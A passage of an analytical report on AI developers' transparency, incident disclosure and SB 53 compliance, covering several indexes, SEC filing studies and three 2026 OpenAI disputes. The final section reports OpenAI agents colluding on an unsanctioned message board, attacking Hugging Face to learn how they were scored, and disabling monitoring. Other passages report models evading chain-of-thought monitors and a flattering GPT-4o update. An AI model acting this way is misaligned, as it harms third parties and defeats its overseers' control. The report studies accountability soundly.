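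Both revisions came after SB 53 was introduced in the legislature but before Governor Newsom signed it. They fit the prediction that companies will make binding promises vaguer, but the companies may have had other reasons for the changes.

The study is more a baseline for California's SB 53 than a test of it. SaferAI scored Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 instead of the Frontier Compliance Framework the company published that December, because the older policy was more comprehensive. OpenAI's official SB 53 framework did not yet exist. California may therefore be unable to enforce the promises in the two highest-scoring documents.

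### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, covers much more than safety. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build a model, what the model can do and what happens after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and appeared in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect.

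Two coders independently answered each of the 1,300 questions and agreed on 89.4 per cent. If they had awarded points at random, at about the rate these companies earned them, they would have agreed a little over half the time. The coding is therefore fairly reliable, but the scores also depend on what information was found. For six companies that did not submit a report, an AI agent searched the same kinds of sources as the human team. For each company, it found extra information on an average of 13 of the 100 questions and missed information the team had found on an average of eight. The team checked the agent's findings and combined them with its own, but a study with only human searchers would probably have recorded some disclosures as missing.

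#### The rise and fall since 2023

| Edition | Average score | Highest score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 | They searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers compiled six |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because companies could publish new facts in the reports they submitted for the index, and on average each did so for 16.6 questions. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. They also added companies that disclose little, such as xAI.

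Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Only seven companies agreed to submit reports in 2025, half as many as the year before. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Of the six companies included in all three editions, these two ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

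#### Which facts companies publish

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the company.

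Seven questions cover monitoring after release, including whether the company discloses security incidents and misuse, coordinates with governments and protects good-faith researchers from legal action. The average score was 43 per cent. IBM answered all seven and OpenAI five, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI answered none.

IBM's total of 95 is the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney share the lowest 2025 score, 14. The spread suggests that companies can be open despite commercial pressure. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a company with a bigger technical lead has more to lose by revealing its methods. A high total also doesn't mean that a model is safe, since a point for disclosing water use counts as much as a point for testing risks.

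The total score also partly reflects effort, because companies saw their provisional scores and could add or correct information. This raised the average by almost ten points. It makes the index a less neutral measurement but helps get more facts published. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about a commitment to protect their model weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 described their protections, some for the first time.

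### Incident reporting, company by company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

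The experts could weight the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot trace a grade back to particular facts, as they can with SaferAI's scores. Some of the questions also have little to do with safety, such as whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

Incident reporting is one of ten topics under "information sharing" and has no separate grade, but the institute published its evidence for each company. The previous edition came out on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), so readers can compare the months before and after SB 53 took effect.

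| Company | Evidence in December 2025 | Evidence in June 2026 | Information-sharing grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promise to tell the US government when a model needs stronger protection; reports on misuse | Procedure for identifying incidents, assembling a response team and reporting by legal deadlines; further misuse reports | B+ |
| OpenAI | No promise to notify governments found; regular misuse reports | No written requirement to notify any outside body; regular misuse reports | B- |
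| Google DeepMind | Aim to share information with authorities if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk; one misuse report | Same | B- |
| Meta | No promise found; no reports on its most capable models | Summaries of internal-use risks to authorities "as appropriate"; promise to update a model's published report after a major incident | D+ |
| xAI | Nothing on notifying governments | Same | D |
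| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | Chinese rules on reporting unlawful content and misuse; Z.ai also described emergency drills | Same Chinese rules | D |
| DeepSeek | Same Chinese rules | Same | D- |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Nothing found | D- |

Anthropic's entry changed most. In December the Future of Life Institute had found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American companies. Anthropic's new procedure refers to both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which is fairly good evidence that legal duties led the company to write it down, though not of how much each law contributed. The comparison is also imperfect because the 2026 edition no longer has a heading for incident-reporting frameworks, so a company could have written one that the table doesn't show.

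OpenAI reported in the institute's survey, sent out in April, that it had no written policy on notifying outsiders, but SB 53 requires it to report critical safety incidents anyway. It may also have answered before it published its official framework in May. In the earlier survey, OpenAI described formal plans for responding to incidents and said it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. A company can be prepared to respond to an incident while promising very little about reporting it.

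The institute cites an August 2025 framework for xAI, from before SB 53 became law. The entry for the three Chinese companies reflects their government's rules more than their own choices. Those rules mainly concern unlawful content, not loss of control.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident were involved.

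#### Other changes by June 2026

The index takes its questions about safety frameworks from SaferAI, which updated its own ratings in July 2026. Five of the nine companies had published frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute found that they had made these more complete as American and European legal deadlines approached. But it also reports that, over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. SaferAI acknowledges that Anthropic explained its decision at length.

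None of the companies had run a controlled trial of how much its assessed flagship model would help people cause harm. Outsiders had tested OpenAI's model by the time its system card came out on release day, but the company disclosed that this testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use" by staff.

### Bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, while results on tests of responsible AI remain sparse. New York City's Local Law 144 has required some disclosure of bias testing since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

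In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, posted by under 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. If recruiters treat a score as one factor among several, and give it no more weight than any other, the tool falls outside the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and do not have to publish the decision. The compliance rate would be 90 per cent if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 6 per cent if 300 did. The researchers could not tell which was closer to the truth, and called this problem "null compliance".

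Almost all the published audits showed selection ratios above the 0.8 rule of thumb. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have avoided publishing them by dropping the tool or deciding that the law did not apply. Published audits may therefore give too favourable a picture of hiring tools in general, a problem the surgeons' report cards also had.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness, based on interviews with 16 people who conduct or study these audits. It concluded that the law had left the industry to define key terms, including what makes an auditor independent.

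#### The comptroller's findings

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Complaints were also hard to make, because staff at the city's 311 helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

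The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases were not proven, but a few borderline judgements cannot explain such a large difference. It suggests that the low compliance in the student study was not only due to employers outside the law's scope.

Legislators could remove much of the ambiguity by making every large employer state whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. A regulator could then check whether the statement was true. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since a developer that reports no incidents may still have had some.

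### The follow-up to Gender Shades

An older study, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested the products themselves. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test how accurately commercial programs guess a person's gender. They named the companies: IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese service. All three programs had error rates below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men and above 20 per cent for darker-skinned women.

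Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit, 2017 | Follow-up, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
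| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups. Amazon and Kairos, which had faced no such publicity, were about as inaccurate for darker-skinned women as the named companies had been a year earlier. Publicity probably prompted the named companies' improvements.

The comparison can't establish this, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 per cent that year, it would have improved by more than IBM without being named. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its program to that kind of picture and improved less on others. The researchers had sent the companies their results privately before publishing them, and the private warning alone might have caused some of the improvement, although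 the companies knew that publication was coming.

Even with these limits, the study has an advantage over the scorecards because it did not rely on companies to describe their own testing. Outsiders chose the test, ran it on products anyone could buy, and measured the error rates again after the companies had responded. The same approach would work for a hiring model or a chatbot on public sale, but not for a model that a developer uses only in-house.

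## Studies that compare disclosures with recorded incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 recorded AI incidents with 18,229 documents that 328 companies had filed with the SEC, the American financial regulator, to find out how often companies leave out risks that later cause harm. In half of the incidents they could match, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident.

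### Securities filings as a record of AI risk

Public companies in the United States must describe their main risks in an annual filing called a Form 10-K. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), the 10-K typically contains more detail than the ordinary annual report, and anyone can read it in the SEC's online database. Companies update the 10-K with quarterly reports and announce important events on a Form 8-K.

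These filings are one of the few places where companies must tell the public about AI risks and may face legal action for misleading statements. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025.

### How the matching worked

About two-thirds of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor of news reports, and the rest came from two other public databases. The OECD monitor also records what the OECD calls hazards, such as the possible stock-market bubble in *Experts Warn of Potential AI Investment Bubble and Economic Risks* (OECD, 2025). Allmendinger and colleagues therefore used a language model to discard OECD records in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and to group reports of the same event.

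The model, Claude Opus 5.5, then assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and identified the companies that had provided or used the system. It had to support each label with a quotation. A smaller model repeated a tenth of the work, and a person checked 100 incidents. The person's labels agreed closely with the main model's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

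The models labeled passages about AI in the companies' filings with the same 24 risk types. The researchers could then check whether a company had disclosed an incident's risk type in the filings in force when the incident began, and whether it did so in its next annual or quarterly report. A company also passed the second check if it reported the incident itself in a current report such as an 8-K.

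Most incidents dropped out at this stage. In 6,771 cases no company involved filed with the SEC, and in another 329 there was no suitable filing either before or after the event. The other 1,901 had four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before? | Risk type disclosed after? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
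| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

### Two incidents at Alphabet

In November 2024, a student asked Google's chatbot Gemini about the difficulties that ageing adults face. Gemini called the student a burden on society and asked the student to die. That January, the annual report of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned that its AI work could create risks "related to harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination" and several other problems. The next report, in February 2025, repeated the warning and added the violation of publicity rights. The incident therefore counts as covered, although Alphabet had disclosed this kind of harm only with the phrase "harmful content" and the 2025 report did not mention the incident.

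The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, which threatened their income and the freedom of the press. Neither annual report disclosed this type of risk, so the incident counts as missed. Alphabet did write that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but that sentence does not identify any particular harm.

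### Which harms companies disclose

The difference between the two Alphabet cases recurs across the sample. Companies disclosed the risk type, before or after the event, for 67 per cent of "system failures", in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 4 of 169 (2 per cent) "social system harms", which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

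The share of incidents missed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but companies do not seem to have learned mainly from their own mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Only 6 per cent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the new disclosures, 94 per cent, came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Many companies probably added similar lists of AI risks at about the same time, much as they had once added standard warnings about cyberattacks. Longer lists reduce the number of missed incidents even if investors learn little from them about a particular company.

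Tesla is an exception. It had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 per cent of its incidents, often in passages about crashes involving its driver-assistance features. Meta had done so before 41 per cent of its incidents.

### Material to whom?

Companies have to disclose a risk to investors only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. If an event is uncertain, American courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A 5 per cent chance of a $20 million fine, for example, has an expected cost of $1 million, which could matter a great deal to a company with revenue of $10 million but hardly at all to Alphabet.

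This standard is called financial materiality. Its defenders argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so a duty to inform investors will also reveal that harm. The alternative, impact materiality, would require a company to disclose serious effects on people even if they never cost the company anything. Double materiality requires both kinds of disclosure. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards take this approach, though none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

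The results are mostly what we would expect if companies disclosed risks according to their financial materiality. A driver whose car crashes can sue the manufacturer, and someone who suffers discrimination can file a complaint. When disinformation makes a whole country's news less trustworthy, it is rarely clear who could sue or for how much. Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a danger to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI failures and safety, the relevant passages named only the company as a victim.

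Some cases fit less well. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon bore some of the cost, but its annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI, probably because an accident that would be material to a small warehouse firm barely affects a company with hundreds of thousands of workers.

Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost them. If a company's disclosures missed an incident, it may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have kept quiet about a material risk. They lean towards the first explanation for social harms and do not treat a missed incident as a breach of the law. They conclude that financial materiality alone is not a sufficient test for what companies should disclose. The data support this if disclosure is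 meant to inform everyone whom AI affects, but the SEC's purpose is to protect investors.

### How far to trust the numbers

#### Broad categories

Matching by risk type is a lenient test of disclosure. Two models rechecked 94 covered incidents, and each classified the company's warning as describing the harm that occurred in 89 of them. But almost half of these warnings were general statements about the company's AI. For example, an incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up counted as covered because Microsoft had written that "AI algorithms may be flawed". A stricter test would count many of the covered incidents as missed, so the finding that companies disclosed about half is better read as a maximum.

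The figure for social harms is more sensitive to the choice of categories. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the match with seven broad groups of risk, and then counted a company's disclosure of any AI harm as a match:

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type, out of 24 | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same broad group, out of 7 | 42% | 33% | 58% |
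| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

With seven groups, a warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate also counts as a warning about damage to public information as a whole. That is too lenient, so the 24 types are the better choice, but the 2 per cent figure depends heavily on them. The safer conclusion is that companies disclose social harms less often than system failures, which is true at all three levels.

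The gap could also have arisen because companies with long lists of risks happened to have more system failures. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. If chance had produced the gap, companies would have disclosed 29 per cent of social harms in advance, but they had disclosed 1 per cent.

#### Incidents that reach the press

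All three databases rely on news coverage, so they overrepresent incidents involving famous companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 per cent of the matched incidents. The true share of missed incidents could be higher or lower than half, because nobody knows how companies treat failures that reporters never hear about.

The records also vary in quality. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash and Sparks Legal Dispute* (2023) describes a false story that hurt the share price of a Chinese technology company. The record dates from May 2023, but its AI-generated summary puts the event in May 2024. A one-year error could make an incident appear to come after a company filing when it actually came before. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for the date each harm began, and their results barely changed when they used the databases' dates instead.

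The largest gap concerns private companies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the SEC's records except Alphabet, but it does not file these reports. Anthropic was also not in the sample, though its share sale in November 2026 brings it under the same rules as Alphabet.

### Incidents that companies name

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) looked for admissions that a harm had occurred, as distinct from warnings about that type of harm. They took 307 incidents involving 21 listed companies from the AI Incident Database and searched each company's filings for the 12 months after the incident. Companies identified the incident in four cases and reported only a related lawsuit or investigation in three more. The other 300, or 97.7 per cent, fell into what Chincholikar and Chawla call the "disclosure shadow".

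The companies had usually written something about AI. In 278 cases, their filings contained general language about the same technology or the same kind of harm as the incident, but only 84 of these covered both. Chincholikar and Chawla also randomly chose 40 incidents for which their search had found no admission, read all the relevant filings, and still found none.

The incidents that companies disclosed tended to have large costs or legal consequences. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed its algorithm-assisted business of buying and selling homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge after its Cruise subsidiary suspended its driverless cars. Companies made no such admission about any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content.

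This agrees with the larger study, in which companies reported 1.7 per cent of incidents, but the two studies are not fully independent because both draw on the AI Incident Database. Chincholikar and Chawla also stress that an incident in the shadow may have been immaterial or already public through another channel.

A company that leaves out an incident can still face legal trouble if it describes the danger as hypothetical. The SEC has settled such charges with Facebook and other companies. In April 2026 hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of Instagram accounts. In its next quarterly report, filed on 30 April, Meta added new warnings about AI agents but did not acknowledge that such a risk had already materialised. Only a court could decide whether that misled investors.

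### Model cards and recorded harm

Developers also describe risks in model cards, which are written mostly for the people who use a model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards on the platform Hugging Face. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had left the template's instructions in place. About 2 per cent of all the cards contained real information about risk.

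Rao and colleagues then compared the risks that developers mentioned with the harms in the AI Incident Database:

| Kind of harm | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

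Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find by testing the model, and much less about how fraudsters might use it. The only warning in one video model's model card was that it "outputs realistic faces", which would not help anyone prevent a deepfake scam.

This comparison is looser than the one with securities filings because it compares all the cards with all the incidents, not each developer's warnings with the harm its own model caused. The shares also include text that developers copied from one another's cards, so a few popular cards have a large influence. The study is good evidence that developers neglect malicious use, but it cannot show which developers did.

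### Share prices after an incident

Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the AI risk behind it. Investors may have already allowed for the risk, but companies that disclose more may also differ in other ways, such as being larger. If the disclosure itself reduces the reaction, companies have a reason to disclose, though a vague warning might protect them as well as a useful one.

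Estimates of how far prices fall are still weak. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21 per cent, but it covers only five American firms, so one severe incident could account for much of the average.

### Reporting AI incidents on Form 8-K

Since 2023, companies have had to use Form 8-K to report material cyberattacks within four business days. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose a similar requirement for AI failures that meaningfully affect a company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. They would also add a section on AI to the annual report and tighten the rules that let companies raise billions of dollars while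 staying private.

Companies currently seldom use the form to report bad news about AI. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. About two-thirds were positive in tone, and most concerned commercial agreements or financial results. With a dedicated item, companies that announce partnerships promptly would find it harder to leave failures for a general warning months later.

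The item would still apply only to material incidents. Zillow would have had to report its losses under it, but disclosed them anyway. Alphabet probably would not have had to report the message to the student or the lost traffic in Turkey, because neither was likely to affect its finances much. The proposal would therefore produce faster and more comparable reports of failures that hurt the company, but few additional reports of failures that hurt only other people.

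Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make such harms material by imposing large fines. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a very large platform's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $300 billion, the maximum fine would be $18 billion, which is large enough to matter to investors.

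## Cases from 2026: published commitments tested by events

Securities filings and incident databases cover hundreds of companies, but they seldom show whether a company kept a specific promise about a specific model. Three disputes involving OpenAI in 2026 come closer to showing this, though no court has yet ruled on any of them. In two, a small watchdog compared OpenAI's policies with its system cards and alleged that the company had broken SB 53. The third began when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test.

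### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, three months before it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The dispute concerned an older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which rates a model's dangerous abilities as High or Critical once they pass certain thresholds. Under that policy, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model rated High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

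Criminals may misuse a model that is good at hacking, or the model may itself be misaligned and use that skill to get around the company's controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, quotes the framework's standard that safeguards against a misaligned model should "sufficiently minimize the risk" that it circumvents human oversight and causes severe harm. The post calls this "super vague" because the same words could apply to any dangerous capability.

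GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it passed the thresholds in all three of the company's tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and whole operations against a simulated network. OpenAI was not certain the model was this capable, but gave it the rating because it could not rule that out.

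The card describes the safeguards against criminals at length. They include identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions and a two-stage monitor that screens conversations. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking part of the system. The card offers much less on the risk from the model itself. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it would argue that its protections are sufficient.

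The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, noticed the gap within days. It argued that the High rating required safeguards against a misaligned model and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Breaking such a commitment could also violate SB 53.

#### OpenAI's answer

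OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". It had already defended itself in a note in the system card, calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" and saying that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

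The evidence on the wording mostly favours the Midas Project. Ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used a model widely in-house. "Probably" leaves some room for OpenAI's reading, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, saw no ambiguity in the documents. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay presenting the Midas Project's findings, that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion as Calvin.

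OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as policy, because a model that can hack but cannot stay on task for more than a few minutes could do little damage on its own. But OpenAI announced the interpretation and the release in the same document, so anyone who had relied on the promise before then could not have known about the extra condition.

The claim about autonomy is harder to defend. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The same system card reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still finding new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. People may have been guiding the model, so this does not prove that it was autonomous. But OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule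 this out, while assuming that the model lacked autonomy, which it could not reliably measure either. The assumption about autonomy allowed the release to go ahead.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, on this temptation. Karnofsky recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it. No public evidence shows that such pressure affected OpenAI's judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would be present at any company that has to delay a product if its own staff find it too capable.

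#### The state's response

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading, is still examining it or never examined it, and other developers with similarly worded policies have no ruling to follow.

The Midas Project needed only public documents to make its accusation against OpenAI, and OpenAI had written the most damaging sentences. If SB 53 had required OpenAI only to file its framework and test results with the state, the accusation would have depended on an official noticing the same problem.

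The Midas Project's accusation would be harder to make now. It treated the Preparedness Framework as binding, but OpenAI's official policy under SB 53 is now the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not tie particular safeguards to a rating.

### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing tiers

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. The system cards did not place any of these models in the risk tiers of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project had pointed out the omission and alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. It was particularly concerned that the company had published no assessment of the risk of losing control of the models.

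#### What OpenAI had promised

Under its framework, OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and there are no tiers for harmful manipulation. This is looser than Forlini's description of the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each of four categories. OpenAI also undertakes to review the tiers when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch, but it does not expressly promise to publish the tiers themselves. It could therefore have assigned tiers internally and published other details without readers being able to tell.

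The Midas Project has a better argument under SB 53 itself, because the risk summaries that the law requires at each release cover the risk of a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed this risk and published nothing about the result, vague wording in its framework would not excuse the omission.

#### The two frameworks compared

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it told Forlini "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI said the newer framework explains how those practices fit the requirements of particular laws. When it introduced the newer framework in May, OpenAI said it applied "relevant parts" of the older one.

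For cyberattacks, leaving out GPT-6 Astra's tier withheld little information. The Preparedness Framework's definition of High, as the GPT-5.3-Codex card gives it, matches the newer framework's definition of Tier 2 almost word for word. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, one level above High, so readers can infer that it is probably at Tier 3.

The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, but OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), mainly when testers instructed them to try. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

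Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade several detection methods, including "chain of thought monitoring". Astra has at least some of this ability. Whether it is reliable enough for Tier 2 is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI's staff have the evidence to decide. Publishing the tier would have disclosed their answer. A four-line table in the system card, with a note that one category has no tiers, would have been enough to do this.

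There is no public sign that the state has acted on the missing tiers. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, although the Attorney General might count the violations differently.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn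 how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI had published a policy for such events two months earlier. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it runs models in isolated environments and looks for incidents through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, and warnings from regulators or the press. Staff follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to judge an incident's severity and decide whom to alert. The company then investigates the cause and decides whether the law requires a report or whether other "external outreach" is advisable.

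OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. That is embarrassing for a company that promises continuous monitoring, but it is hard to find a commitment in the incident section that the delay clearly broke. OpenAI had not said how quickly it would detect an incident, nor had it promised to warn the people affected or publish a count of incidents. The Midas Project's method of comparing documents also would not have revealed the attack, which Hugging Face discovered because it was the victim.

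#### What became known, and to whom

Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. More details came out from several sources over the next four months. Some of the later press reports appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a separate lawsuit by four campaign groups against five AI companies.

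| When | What became known | Who disclosed it | Who learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, days after the attack | That OpenAI's agents were responsible | Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack | The two companies |
| 21 July | The attack and a general account of it | OpenAI | Everyone |
| August | The number of agents, how they co-operated and their apparent motive | METR, with OpenAI's co-operation | Everyone |
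| 23 September | Attempts on other targets, and access to an Australian government website | The press | Everyone |
| Early October | Agents used in-house could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI | Everyone |
| By 16 November | More than 80 losses of control during testing, as the state alleges | OpenAI told the Attorney General, who put it in the complaint | The state, then everyone |
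| Still undisclosed | The details of most of those events | Nobody | OpenAI |

OpenAI was fairly open about the attack itself once it knew. How open it was about the rest is harder to judge, because only the company knows how much there was to disclose.

#### Whether SB 53 required a report

The attack fits SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident poorly, although it looks like the kind of event a law on frontier AI should cover.

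| Kind of incident | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury | No: there is no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No: there are no known deaths, and no known damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control in the ordinary sense, but there is no known injury |
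| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

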